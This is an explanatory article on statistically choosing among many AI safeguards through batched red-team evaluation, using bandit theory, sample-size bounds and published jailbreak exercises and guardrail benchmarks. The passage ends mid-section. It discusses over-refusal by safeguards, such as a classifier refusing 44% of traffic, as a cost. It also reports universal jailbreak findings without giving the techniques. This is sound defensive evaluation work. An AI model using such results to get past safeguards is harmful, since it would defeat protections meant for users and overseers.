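# How many rounds of costly evaluation it takes to pick the best of many AI safeguards

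## Candidates, trials, rounds and mistakes: the terms of the problem

Safeguards are measures meant to stop an AI system from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A safeguard may be a filter on what users type, a classifier that reads the model's answers, a prompt that precedes every conversation, or a change to the model's training. To compare several possible safeguards, a developer can have red-teamers, who may be people or programs, try to get harmful behaviour past each one. Reviewers then judge which attempts worked.

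Suppose a team has 64 candidate safeguards, and its reviewers return scores about three weeks after each set of attacks. The team could test all 64 heavily once and pick the winner, but most of the effort would go to candidates that a light test would have ruled out. Or it could test all 64 lightly, drop the worst and test the rest again, waiting about three weeks for scores each time. Statisticians study this trade-off as the batched multi-armed bandit problem. The team wants to learn from their research how many times it has to look at results before it can choose.

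### The bandit model

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average rewards. A learner picks one option at a time and observes the reward from that pick. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 because he was concerned about patients in medical trials that continued unchanged while one treatment was visibly doing worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush studied human learning with a two-levered gambling machine called a "two-armed bandit", after "one-armed bandit", the old slang for a slot machine.

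Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, reduced the problem to two coins of unknown bias. A player chooses a coin for each toss and earns a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can earn up to 50 cents less per toss, on average, than one who knows which coin is better. A simple rule that uses only the last result, keeping the coin after heads and switching after tails, cuts that worst-case loss to about 17 cents per toss in the long run.

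The *candidates* are the K safeguards being compared, which bandit researchers call arms. A *trial*, or pull, is one scored test of one candidate, such as an attack attempt that a reviewer judges blocked (1) or not blocked (0). T is the total number of trials or uses. A candidate's *block rate*, or mean reward, is the probability that it blocks an attack drawn from the test distribution. The *gap*, Δ, is the difference in block rate between the best candidate and another one. If the best blocks 95% of attacks and another blocks 85%, the gap is 0.10. The runner-up has the smallest gap, which makes it the hardest candidate to distinguish from the best.

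A filter that refused every request would have a perfect block rate, so a usable score must also penalize refusals of harmless requests. The mathematics below works for any score between 0 and 1, including one with this penalty.

The standard model makes two strong assumptions. Each candidate's results are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and what the learner tests now does not change what later tests would show. Attackers who learn from their failures violate both assumptions.

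### Rounds and schedules

Robbins's player sees each toss before choosing the next. If a team worked this way and waited three weeks after every trial, its first thousand trials would take almost 58 years, so it has to work in *rounds*. A round, or batch, is a set of trials fixed in advance. The team sees all the results together before it chooses the next set. M is the number of rounds.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, point out that all clinical trials run in batches, because doctors cannot wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next. Informally, a pilot is followed by a full trial and then by diffusion to everyone who may benefit. The pilot and usually the full trial are for finding out which treatment works (exploration), and diffusion is for using it (exploitation). Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*,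 add the example of crowdsourcing, where the crowd takes a while to answer each set of queries, so a deadline limits the number of sets. Whether batching matters depends on how long results take to arrive. Tuynman and Degenne (2025), in *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration*, contrast online advertising, where a click can come back quickly enough for a learner to adapt after almost every view, with drugs whose effects take months to appear. Red-teaming with human review is much closer to the drug example than to online advertising.

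A *fixed schedule* (static grid) sets the sizes of all rounds before testing starts. Under an *adaptive schedule* (adaptive grid), the team chooses the size of each round after seeing the earlier results. A fixed schedule fixes only the sizes. A team that books reviewers for 6,400 trials in each of three rounds has a fixed schedule, but it can still use the second 6,400 on whichever candidates did well in the first round. With M = 1 the learner has no chance to react to results, and with M = T it can react after every trial, like Robbins's player.

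Papers on total loss often count the final stretch, when the learner has stopped experimenting and only uses the candidate that has done best, as a round, so their M rounds contain only M − 1 rounds of testing. *Batched successive elimination* (BaSE), the method of Gao and colleagues, is an example. In every round but the last, it tests all surviving candidates equally and drops those clearly below the leader. In the last round, it commits to one candidate.

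Bandit models usually count only trials and rounds, leaving out three practical terms. The *review delay* is the time from the end of a round's trials until their scores arrive, which is three weeks for the team of 64. The *round price* is the cost of set-up, coordination and waiting for one more round, excluding its trials. An *automated judge* is a language model or classifier that scores trials cheaply in place of a human reviewer, but may be biased.

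### How far an average can stray

The team observes only a safeguard's average over n trials, which varies by chance around its true block rate. Wassily Hoeffding bounded the probability of large deviations in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the bound for independent random variables, each confined to its own interval. The probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/S), where S is the sum of the squared lengths of the intervals.

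To compare two candidates, run n trials of each and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a sum of 2n terms, and each term lies in an interval of length 1/n, because one result between 0 and 1 counts for one n-th of its average. So S = 2n × (1/n²) = 2/n. Writing w for the deviation gives

P(the observed difference exceeds the true difference by w or more) ≤ exp(−n·w²),

and the same bound holds for falling short by w or more.

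Now suppose the team simply picks the candidate with the higher average. It goes wrong only if the observed difference strays by at least the whole gap Δ in the wrong direction, which has probability at most exp(−n·Δ²). To keep this below an allowed error probability δ, the team needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / Δ²

trials of each candidate. The gap enters squared, so halving it quadruples the trials. The error probability enters through a logarithm, which makes extra certainty cheap: going from δ = 5% to δ = 0.5% multiplies the trials by less than two.

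With 64 candidates, any of the 63 inferior ones might score higher than the best by luck. Allowing each of them an error probability of δ/63 keeps the total error probability at most δ. The calculation below assumes δ = 5% and equal testing of all candidates.

| Smallest gap | Trials per candidate, 2 candidates | Trials per candidate, 64 candidates | Total trials, 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
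| 0.20 | 75 | 179 | 11,456 |
| 0.10 | 300 | 714 | 45,696 |
| 0.05 | 1,199 | 2,856 | 182,784 |
| 0.02 | 7,490 | 17,848 | 1,142,272 |

These figures somewhat overstate the number of trials needed. Hoeffding's bound allows for the noisiest possible results, which come from a candidate that blocks half of all attacks. Results vary much less when the block rate is near 0% or 100%. For two candidates with block rates close to 95%, a normal approximation gives roughly a twelfth of the table's two-candidate figure. But good safeguards also tend to differ by less, and the number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, which soon cancels the reduction.

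The last column shows why a team might want more than one round. Equal testing gives every candidate the number of trials that only the closest contest requires. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010) showed in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* that a learner that can adapt its testing to earlier results needs a total of the order of the sum of 1/Δ² over the candidates, up to a factor logarithmic in K. (The best candidate has no gap of its own, so they assign it the smallest one.) If the runner-up trails by 0.05 and the other 62 candidates by 0.20, the best and the runner-up contribute 400 each and the others 25 each, for a sum of 2,350. Equal testing takes 64 × 400 = 25,600 in the same units, about eleven times as many. If all 63 gaps were the same, adapting would gain nothing and the team might as well test in a single round. The team won't know which situation it is in until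 the first results arrive.

### Three ways to count a mistake

How many rounds are enough depends on what the team is trying to avoid, and bandit theorists have three different measures of this.

*Regret* is the total loss, over all T trials or uses, from not having used the best candidate each time. It is the sum of the gaps of the candidates used. If the team runs 100 trials on each of its 64 candidates and their average gap is 0.10, the regret is 6,400 × 0.10 = 640, which means that, on average, 640 more attacks got through than if the best candidate had faced them all. The player in Robbins's coin game cares only about regret. Robbins noted that the game has no terminal decision, so the player never has to announce which coin is better.

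The *probability of a wrong final choice* is the chance that the one candidate the learner names after testing is not the best. Only this final choice counts, not what happens during testing. Researchers call the task of picking the best candidate *best-arm identification*.

The *shortfall*, which most papers call simple regret, is the gap between the best candidate and the one finally chosen. It also leaves out the testing phase, but it measures the size of the error. If the best safeguard blocks 95% of attacks, choosing one that blocks 94.9% gives a shortfall of 0.001, and choosing one that blocks 60% gives a shortfall of 0.35. A right-or-wrong score treats the two errors alike, which Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008) criticized in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*.

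The same paper gives two medical examples that carry over well to safeguards. In a trial for a severe disease, the test subjects are ill, so every patient on the worse treatment is a real loss, and the experimenters should keep regret low. A company testing skin cream formulas has a test phase separate from the sale of the product, so it cares about the quality of the cream it sells and not about regret during testing.

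A laboratory red-team exercise is like the skin cream example. The attackers work for the developer or under contract to it, and the harmful output goes into a log. If a weak candidate lets through 640 extra attacks, nobody is hurt and the team learns that the candidate is weak. Trials cost money, but testing a bad safeguard costs as much as testing a good one, so the expense belongs in the budget and not in the regret. Bubeck and colleagues were led to shortfall by the same observation about Go-playing programs, which take as much computing time to simulate a bad move as a good one.

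A live comparison is like testing treatments for a severe disease, because failures during the test harm people. The team routes real users' conversations to different safeguards and observes the results. Some of those users are attackers, so the 640 extra successes are harmful outputs given to people who wanted them. Regret is the right measure here because it counts each of these failures.

Since the laboratory team will also deploy its choice in the end, regret could be measured over testing and deployment together, but this would count laboratory failures as heavily as real ones. The harm that follows a laboratory exercise is the shortfall multiplied by the number of attacks the deployed safeguard later faces. A shortfall of 0.02 over a million attacks means 20,000 extra successful attacks, however the testing was done.

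Keeping regret low during testing can conflict with making a good final choice. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller the regret a method guarantees during testing, the larger the shortfall it must risk at the end. Good regret-minimising methods hold their regret to the order of ln T. For three or more candidates with distinct block rates below 100%, the theorem then implies that, for some ordering of the candidates, the expected shortfall shrinks no faster than a power of 1/T. Testing all candidates equally makes it shrink exponentially in T. A low-regret method soon stops spending trials on candidates that look poor, so if the best candidate has an unlucky start, it gets few later trials to correct the error. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey of the field, concludes that shortfall calls for different algorithms. However,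 the theorem concerns large T, and Bubeck and colleagues also found that some low-regret methods end up with the smaller shortfall for small or moderate numbers of trials. The theorem is therefore a weak guide for a team with a few hundred trials.

That leaves the choice between identification and shortfall for laboratory work. Audibert and colleagues tied the two together with a short inequality, which holds when scores lie between 0 and 1:

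smallest gap × P(wrong choice) ≤ expected shortfall ≤ P(wrong choice).

They concluded that the two measures behave alike up to a second-order term, so studying only the error probability does no harm. This is reasonable for fixed gaps and a growing number of trials, but it helps less with 64 candidates, a dozen of which are rewordings of the same prompt. If the smallest gap is 0.001 and the probability of a wrong choice is 10%, the expected shortfall could lie anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.1. By the formula above, separating two candidates that differ by 0.001, which is only one attack in a thousand, takes about three million trials of each.

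A common compromise is to accept any candidate within a tolerance ε of the best. With ε = 0.02, near-ties stop mattering and the table's last row becomes roughly the worst case. For most laboratory comparisons of safeguards, finding a candidate within tolerance, or one with a small shortfall, seems closer to what a developer needs than finding the exact winner. But *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) describes best-arm identification, which seeks the exact winner, as the dominant setting in the field and shortfall as the least understood measure. Many of the available bounds on rounds therefore concern the exact winner.

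### Stopping when sure, or when the trials run out

A team that cares only about its final choice must still decide when to stop testing. In *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014) split any strategy into three parts: a sampling rule for picking the next candidate to test, a stopping rule for ending the testing, and a recommendation rule for naming the winner. Researchers work in one of two settings.

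Under *fixed confidence*, the team sets δ in advance and tests until it can name the best candidate with error probability at most δ, whatever the block rates are. A developer that has promised a regulator 95% confidence is in this position. The number of trials depends on the results, and the team tries to keep it small. *Sample complexity* is the number of trials a method needs to reach its goal; Kaufmann and colleagues use its expected value. When results come in rounds, the number of rounds is uncertain too, and Tuynman and Degenne track it separately as *batch complexity*.

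Under *fixed budget*, the number of trials is fixed beforehand, and the team tries to minimize the probability of a wrong choice. A team faces this problem when it has a launch date or a closed contract with a red-team firm. It will get an answer on time, but it can't say beforehand how reliable that answer will be because it doesn't know the gaps between candidates.

Stopping when sure, the fixed-confidence setting, can take fewer observations than a test of fixed size because an easy comparison can end early. For two normally distributed options whose two means are known, with only their order in doubt, Abraham Wald's sequential test from the 1940s needs on average a quarter of the observations that a fixed-size test needs at small δ. But Kaufmann and colleagues showed that this advantage depends on knowing the means. With unknown means and two normally distributed options of known variance,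 the two settings are equally hard at small δ. Fixed confidence is harder when the two options are scored 0 or 1 on each trial, as when an attack is either blocked or not.

Fixed confidence also needs a stopping rule that allows for repeated looks at the data. Robbins's classic warning concerns a test that gives a false positive about once in a thousand times when the sample size is fixed. An experimenter who checks after every observation and stops at the first positive result is certain to get one eventually, even if there is nothing to find. A team can make this mistake honestly by ending its tests on the day its favourite safeguard takes the lead.

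Rounds make this problem much milder, because a team with five rounds looks at the results only five times and can allow each look an error probability of δ/5. In the example with 64 candidates and δ = 5%, the number of trials per candidate needed to shrink the margin of error w to 0.10 then rises from 714 to 875, an increase of less than a quarter.

Not knowing the gap adds even more trials. The team has to plan the round before it sees any results, and it can declare a winner only if the observed difference is bigger than the margin w. If the true gap equals the margin, the observed difference will fall below it about half the time, and the team must pay for another round and wait another three weeks. To be nearly certain of finishing in the planned round, the team needs a margin of about half the true gap. By the square law, halving the margin takes four times as many trials.

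## What a red-team trial of a safeguard measures and costs

The formulas above treat a trial as a single number, 1 for a blocked attack and 0 for one that got through. Each trial consists of an attempt by a person or a program to get harmful output, the resulting output, and a judgment of how harmful it is. A team's choices about each of these affect what the trial measures and how many trials the team needs.

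### From attempt to verdict

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a complete evaluation by a hypothetical developer. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get the requests fulfilled despite the safeguards, in any order and with any input they like. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The result for each red-teamer is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent.

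Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a detailed account of a red-team trial in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested classifiers that read prompts and answers and block the harmful ones, following written rules about what is allowed. The testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. They had ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's answer on a checklist of details. By that standard, nine of the testers' reports contained successful answers to more than six of the ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail of the unrestricted model's answer, no report contained more than five successful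 answers. Only the threshold differed between the two counts, so a block rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold used.

An attack may also fail because the underlying model refuses it, without any help from the safeguard. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) separates the two cases by sorting each response into one of five outcomes: the guardrail blocked it, the model only refused, the model only gave harmful content, the model did both, or it did neither. The model did both in 259 of 5,000 responses, refusing and then partly answering anyway. The paper also compares attack success with and without the guardrail. With one model, a text guardrail stopped all the text attacks that had succeeded without it, but it only lowered the success figure for image attacks from 60 to 59.

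When a team is ranking candidate safeguards, trials in which the model would have refused anyway are mostly wasted. If the model refuses nine attacks in ten without a safeguard, only one trial in ten tests the safeguard. Sharma and colleagues wasted far fewer trials this way in their automated tests, because the model without classifiers blocked only 14% of the attempts.

Trials also test the software around a safeguard. One report in Anthropic's exercise looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to a software error, which let up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the classifier had flagged the output. A bug like this would make a good safeguard lose to a mediocre one that didn't have it.

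### Counting blocks, breaches or hours

A team can replay a fixed set of attack prompts against every candidate safeguard. This gives a block rate directly and is close to what bandit theory assumes. Alternatively, the team can have people attack the running system and change their approach after each failure. The share of blocked attempts is then hard to interpret, because a persistent tester may fail hundreds of times before one attempt works.

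For live exercises, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore count something rarer. Their "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. They put four successive Anthropic systems before human testers:

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries |
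|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier: reads the answer together with the prompt | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade: a cheap classifier sends suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production grade: the first stage reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The rates fall from top to bottom. The last system may well be the most robust, as the authors describe it, but the counts are weak evidence for that. If the exchange classifier were exactly as easy to break as its predecessor, it would still have two or fewer of the two systems' 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance, given each system's share of the queries. The same calculation for the production-grade system against the last generation gives about 15%. Both calculations treat every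 query as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

The exercises differed in other ways too. The first two systems protected different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. For the last two, Anthropic raised the top reward, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers practice questions. Each change was sensible, but together they make it harder to tell whether better results came from a better safeguard or from a change in the test.

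Another measure is how long testers take to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Expert testers took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have distinguished between them.

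One break-in time per safeguard can expose a very weak candidate, but it is nearly useless for choosing between two good ones. Suppose the times follow an exponential distribution, like the waiting time for a random event. If two safeguards are equally strong, the second will last at least r times as long as the first with probability 1/(1 + r). It would therefore last at least twice as long by luck in one comparison out of three, and at least 40 times as long in one out of 41.

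### What the exercises cost

Sharma and colleagues tested one candidate safeguard in their main exercise. They received 800 applications, invited 405 people and counted 183 as active. They estimate from usage logs and testers' own reports that the testing took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak report and paid $95,000 in all, or about $20 per estimated hour. The exercise lasted two months, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work.

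Anthropic then opened a revised system to the public for a week in February 2025. It reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the system and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody answered all eight questions in the first five days, so a trial that ended then would have missed the four participants who later did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, or about $15 per hour spent by all participants.

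Contests that compare models from several developers are similar in size. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with a prize pool of $171,800. British and American government institutes coordinated the judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes another, which tested attacks planted in material that an AI agent reads. Its two main waves took two weeks, and 464 people held 271,588 chats with 13 models. They submitted 67,634 attacks, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is about 13% per submission but 3% per chat, because testers could try several times before submitting.

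Prize money per hour understates the price of testing. Most participants in a contest win nothing, but a developer that hires testers has to pay for the unsuccessful hours too. It also has to pay staff to set up the systems, answer questions and check reports. For the four systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues report the maximum rewards ($25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign) and, for the production-grade system only, an estimated 1,736 hours of effort. They don't report the total paid, the number of testers or the length of each campaign.

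The review delay is even harder to find, because Cunningham and colleagues publish no figure for it. In the public demo, an automated judge scored answers while people were still testing, and the company took three more days to confirm the results after the demo closed. Testers in both contests got feedback in real time. The three weeks in the example with 64 candidates are therefore an assumption about slow expert review, and a team should replace them with its own figure. A delay of three days would make extra rounds far more attractive.

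None of these exercises had human testers attack dozens of candidate safeguards for the same model. Anthropic's two papers, published a year apart, and its public demo cover six systems that faced outside testers, each in a separate exercise. The company was improving a design between tests, while a bandit learner chooses among existing designs. To make choices within a design, Anthropic's researchers mostly used stored data. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, compared many variants of their cheapest classifier on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming.

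Even a few components can produce dozens of candidate safeguards, since six that can each be on or off make 64 combinations. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends gathering evidence on all safeguards combined or on individual components. Testing the six components individually would take fewer trials, but it would not show how they overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that adding their internal classifier, which takes little compute, to a stronger external one helped more than adding a second external one, because the internal classifier's errors were more independent of the first external classifier's errors.

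The institute also tells developers to use third parties and to reassess safeguards regularly, but lets them decide how often. Reassessment is needed because new attacks can weaken a safeguard that was adequate at launch. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its models every 24 hours to fix known vulnerabilities and has a month to bring a rising risk back down. They say the month is an arbitrary placeholder.

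### False refusals and the refusal limit

The system tested in Anthropic's two-month exercise refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had chosen to put robustness first, and they say that such refusal rates are impractical. The 4,720 hours of testing therefore measured the strength of a safeguard that nobody would deploy.

A false refusal, or false positive, occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define the false-positive rate as the probability that a guardrail (a filter or classifier around a model) rejects content, given that it is safe. They argue that stronger security often reduces usability, particularly in medicine and law, where legitimate questions resemble dangerous ones. XSTest, one of the tests built for such cases, checks whether a guardrail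 wrongly flags harmless prompts that contain alarming language (*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, 2026).

Because attacks are rare, a safeguard with a low false-refusal rate can still turn away many more harmless users than attackers. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are attacks. A safeguard that blocks all 100 and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest will turn away about 5,000 harmless users, or 50 for each attacker.

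If the score includes a penalty for false refusals, the team must decide how many annoyed users equal one successful attack, and for weapons questions few people would want to put their name to that number. Developers more often set a limit. The best safeguard is then the one with the highest block rate among the candidates that stay under it:

choose the candidate with the highest block rate, subject to: refusal rate ≤ limit.

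Sharma and colleagues used this rule to tune their improved classifiers. A classifier scores each text and blocks it if the score is above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests. They tried combinations of thresholds for prompts and answers, and kept the one that caught the most attacks while meeting three limits on false positives. One limit allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. On real traffic, the resulting system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of the model alone.

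To compare classifiers fairly, the team can adjust their thresholds so that all have the same refusal rate before red-teaming begins. It can measure that rate by running logged harmless conversations through the candidates, which requires no attackers. A prompt or a change in training has no threshold to adjust, so the team drops any such candidate that exceeds the refusal limit. The team then has only the block rate left to learn, which gives the problem the form that bandit methods require.

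Safeguards calibrated to the same refusal rate can still differ in production. Cunningham and colleagues set both their last-generation system and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but in production the first refused 0.073% and the second 0.038%, almost a twofold difference. If a guardrail reads the protected model's internal activity, an update to that model can also shift the rate. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double, or fall to half or less, at an unchanged threshold.

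Small test sets cannot confirm that a safeguard meets a strict limit on false refusals either. If a safeguard flags none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, its true refusal rate on prompts of this kind could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with none flagged, though testing on harmless prompts is the cheaper half of the evaluation.

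### What guardrail comparisons have found

Studies that replay fixed prompts can compare many more candidates. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues ran 15 defences on 1,844 malicious and 9,543 harmless prompts in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025). They also used a second set of 376 malicious and 10,327 harmless prompts, from collections they had not used to train their own classifiers. The table shows six of the defences, with false-flag rates calculated from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

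| Guardrail | Attacks flagged, first set | Harmless flagged, first set | Attacks flagged, second set | Harmless flagged, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa classifier | 96.3% | 0.4% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 1.9% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 85.9% | 0.3% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| NeMo-inspired filter | 84.7% | 36% | 51.9% | about 63% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 0.8% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
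| Random forest | 61.8% | 0.1% | 39.6% | under 0.1% |

The authors trained the DeBERTa, GPT-2 and random forest classifiers themselves, on prompts from the same collections as the first set, so those three had an advantage on that set. The authors work at IBM, which also makes Granite Guardian.

In the first set, the NeMo-inspired filter blocks nearly as many attacks as the GPT-2 classifier, but it flags over a third of harmless prompts. If defences may flag at most 2% of harmless prompts, the DeBERTa classifier is easily the best in the first set. In the second set it exceeds that limit, and the best of all 15 defences is the GPT-2 classifier, which catches far fewer attacks. This change might be due only to how the thresholds were set. DeBERTa separates attacks from harmless prompts slightly better across all thresholds in both sets, so it might be the best again if the team recalibrated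 it on the new prompts. A team that calibrates on one kind of traffic and deploys on another can pick the wrong candidate, and running more trials on the first kind will not help.

Some studies combine both kinds of error into one score. Kumar and colleagues, who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI and include its product in their comparison, rank guardrails mainly by weighted F1, which averages performance on harmful and harmless prompts, weighted by the number of each. Adding harmless prompts to the test can therefore change the ranking even if no guardrail changes its behaviour. A block rate at a fixed refusal limit avoids this problem.

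In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their company's product on AI agents that can use tools, for example to move money or delete files. They ran 400 scenarios on four models under four conditions, for 1,600 runs per condition. The unsafe rate was 10.6% without a guardrail, 8.1% when the guardrail checked the agent's text, 7.7% when it checked each proposed action, and 7.1% when it also let the agent revise its plan. The three guardrails had false-positive rates between 1.7% and 2.2%.

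The last two guardrails beat having none by a statistically significant margin, and the first fell just short of significance. But Verma and colleagues found no significant difference between checking text and checking actions, or between checking actions with and without revision. This is unsurprising, because a study large enough to show that guardrails work can easily be far too small to show which one works best. By the normal approximation explained below, telling 8.1% from 7.7% takes about 56,000 runs per guardrail, and even telling 8.1% from 7.1% takes almost 9,000.

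Which check did better also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking only the text gave an unsafe rate of 2.4%, against 6.8% for checking actions. Checking actions did better with the other three models, so a developer choosing a safeguard for one model would do well to ignore the average over all four.

### When failures are rare

Good safeguards fail rarely, which changes the number of trials a team needs. On a sample of prompts from their red-team exercise, Sharma and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 14% for a safety-trained model alone, 2% with a classifier on prompts, and 0.5% with a second classifier on answers.

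Take two candidates that let through 1% and 0.5% of attacks. The gap is 0.005, but the worse candidate fails twice as often. The team wants at most a 5% chance of declaring a difference in a given direction when there is none (one-sided error) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (power). In the normal approximation, these requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, and a result that fails with probability p has variance p(1 − p). This gives

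n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) / 0.005² ≈ 3,700

trials of each candidate. The team would expect to see about 37 failures of one and 18 of the other.

Hoeffding's bound gives a very different answer. Let the team declare a difference when the observed gap exceeds w. The bound on a false alarm is exp(−n·w²), which must equal 0.05. The bound on missing a true gap of 0.005 is exp(−n·(0.005 − w)²), which must equal 0.20. Solving each equation for its margin and adding the two margins gives

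0.005 = (√ln 20 + √ln 5) / √n, so n ≈ (3.00 / 0.005)² ≈ 360,000.

The second figure is almost a hundred times the first. A factor of about 34 arises because the bound does not account for how little the results vary when failures are this rare. The remaining factor of three comes from requiring a guarantee that holds for every n instead of an approximation. Bounds that account for the low variance, such as Bernstein's inequality, need on the order of 10,000 trials.

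A team that plans its budget with the distribution-free formula may conclude that comparing good safeguards would exceed that budget. It should use the variance instead, but be wary of the normal approximation when it expects only a handful of failures, and of errors in the verdicts. Anthropic found that 0.26% of the automated judge's verdicts in its public demo would have changed after a corrected second run. That hardly matters when candidates differ by ten percentage points, but it matters here because they differ by only half a point.

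### When one tester makes many attempts

Both calculations assume independent trials. Attempts by the same person are not independent, since a skilled tester succeeds more often than a beginner and tends to reuse whatever worked. Survey statisticians handle this with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. If each tester makes m attempts, and any two attempts by the same tester have correlation ρ, then

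design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

With 20 attempts per tester and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 20 attempts provide as much information as about 4 independent ones (20/4.8). More attempts by the same person add little, since at this correlation even a thousand provide less information than five independent ones. Matching the 3,700 independent trials from the last calculation would take about 17,800 attempts, or almost 900 testers making 20 attempts each. Neither Anthropic's exercises nor the contest with 464 participants had that many people.

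The value of 0.2 is an illustration, and a team should estimate its own from a first round in which each tester makes several attempts. Some clustering is likely. Only four of the 339 people in Anthropic's demo answered all eight questions. The organizers of the contest with 13 models removed duplicate attacks on the same model and target, but their method recognizes only identical copies, so a slightly reworded attack still counts as new. Results also cluster by question. In the exercise by Sharma and colleagues, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, so a candidate tested on more of the easy questions would look worse than it was.

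Much of this problem goes away if the same testers attack every candidate with the same questions. A strong tester then lowers every candidate's block rate, and this shared effect cancels when the team subtracts one rate from another. The difference still depends on whether a tester is better at breaking one candidate than another. Testers also improve with practice, so the team should vary which candidate each tester attacks first. In the contest with 13 models, the first model the website offered each participant was effectively random.

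Testers made about 80 attempts per hour in Anthropic's public demo and about 115 against the production-grade system. At 100 per hour, making 3,700 attempts on each of the team's 64 candidates would take roughly 2,400 hours and, at $20 per hour, cost $47,000. A design effect of 4.8 raises this to about 11,400 hours and $227,000, excluding staff time and expert review. That is more than twice the effort of Anthropic's two-month exercise, yet it gives each candidate only enough attempts for a single comparison between two candidates, with no allowance for the other 62. Weak candidates need far less testing. If attempts are independent, fewer than 200 on each safeguard are enough to tell one that lets through 5% of attacks from one that lets through 0.5%.

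## How batched successive elimination works

A team that tests every safeguard lightly and drops the weak ones needs a rule for when to drop a candidate. The best safeguard may do badly in the first round by chance, and dropped candidates are not tested again. Successive elimination is a rule that keeps the probability of dropping the best safeguard below a chosen level.

### From single trials to rounds

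Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) introduced the method in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They start with an artificial case in which the learner knows all K block rates but not which rate belongs to which candidate. The learner can then calculate how many trials will identify the worst candidate, run that many on each one, drop the candidate with the lowest average, and continue with the next worst. Each candidate gets on the order of ln(K/δ)/Δ² trials, where Δ is its gap.

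In the realistic version, the learner knows nothing about the gaps. It tests every survivor once, compares the averages so far, drops any candidate that trails the leader by at least 2α, and repeats until one is left. After t such sweeps,

α = √(ln(c·K·t²/δ) / t),

where c is a constant slightly above 4. The t² is there because the learner looks at the results after every sweep, and the error probabilities of all these looks must add up to no more than δ. The total number of trials is only a little higher than in the artificial case.

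With 64 candidates and δ = 5%, it takes about 48,000 sweeps before the formula guarantees that a rival 0.1 behind the leader has been removed. With one look per sweep and three weeks per look, that would take almost 2,800 years.

Gao and colleagues kept the elimination rule but applied it only at the end of each round. Their algorithm, BaSE, takes K, T, M, a schedule t₁ < t₂ < … < t_M = T that says when each round ends, and a caution parameter γ. It runs as follows:

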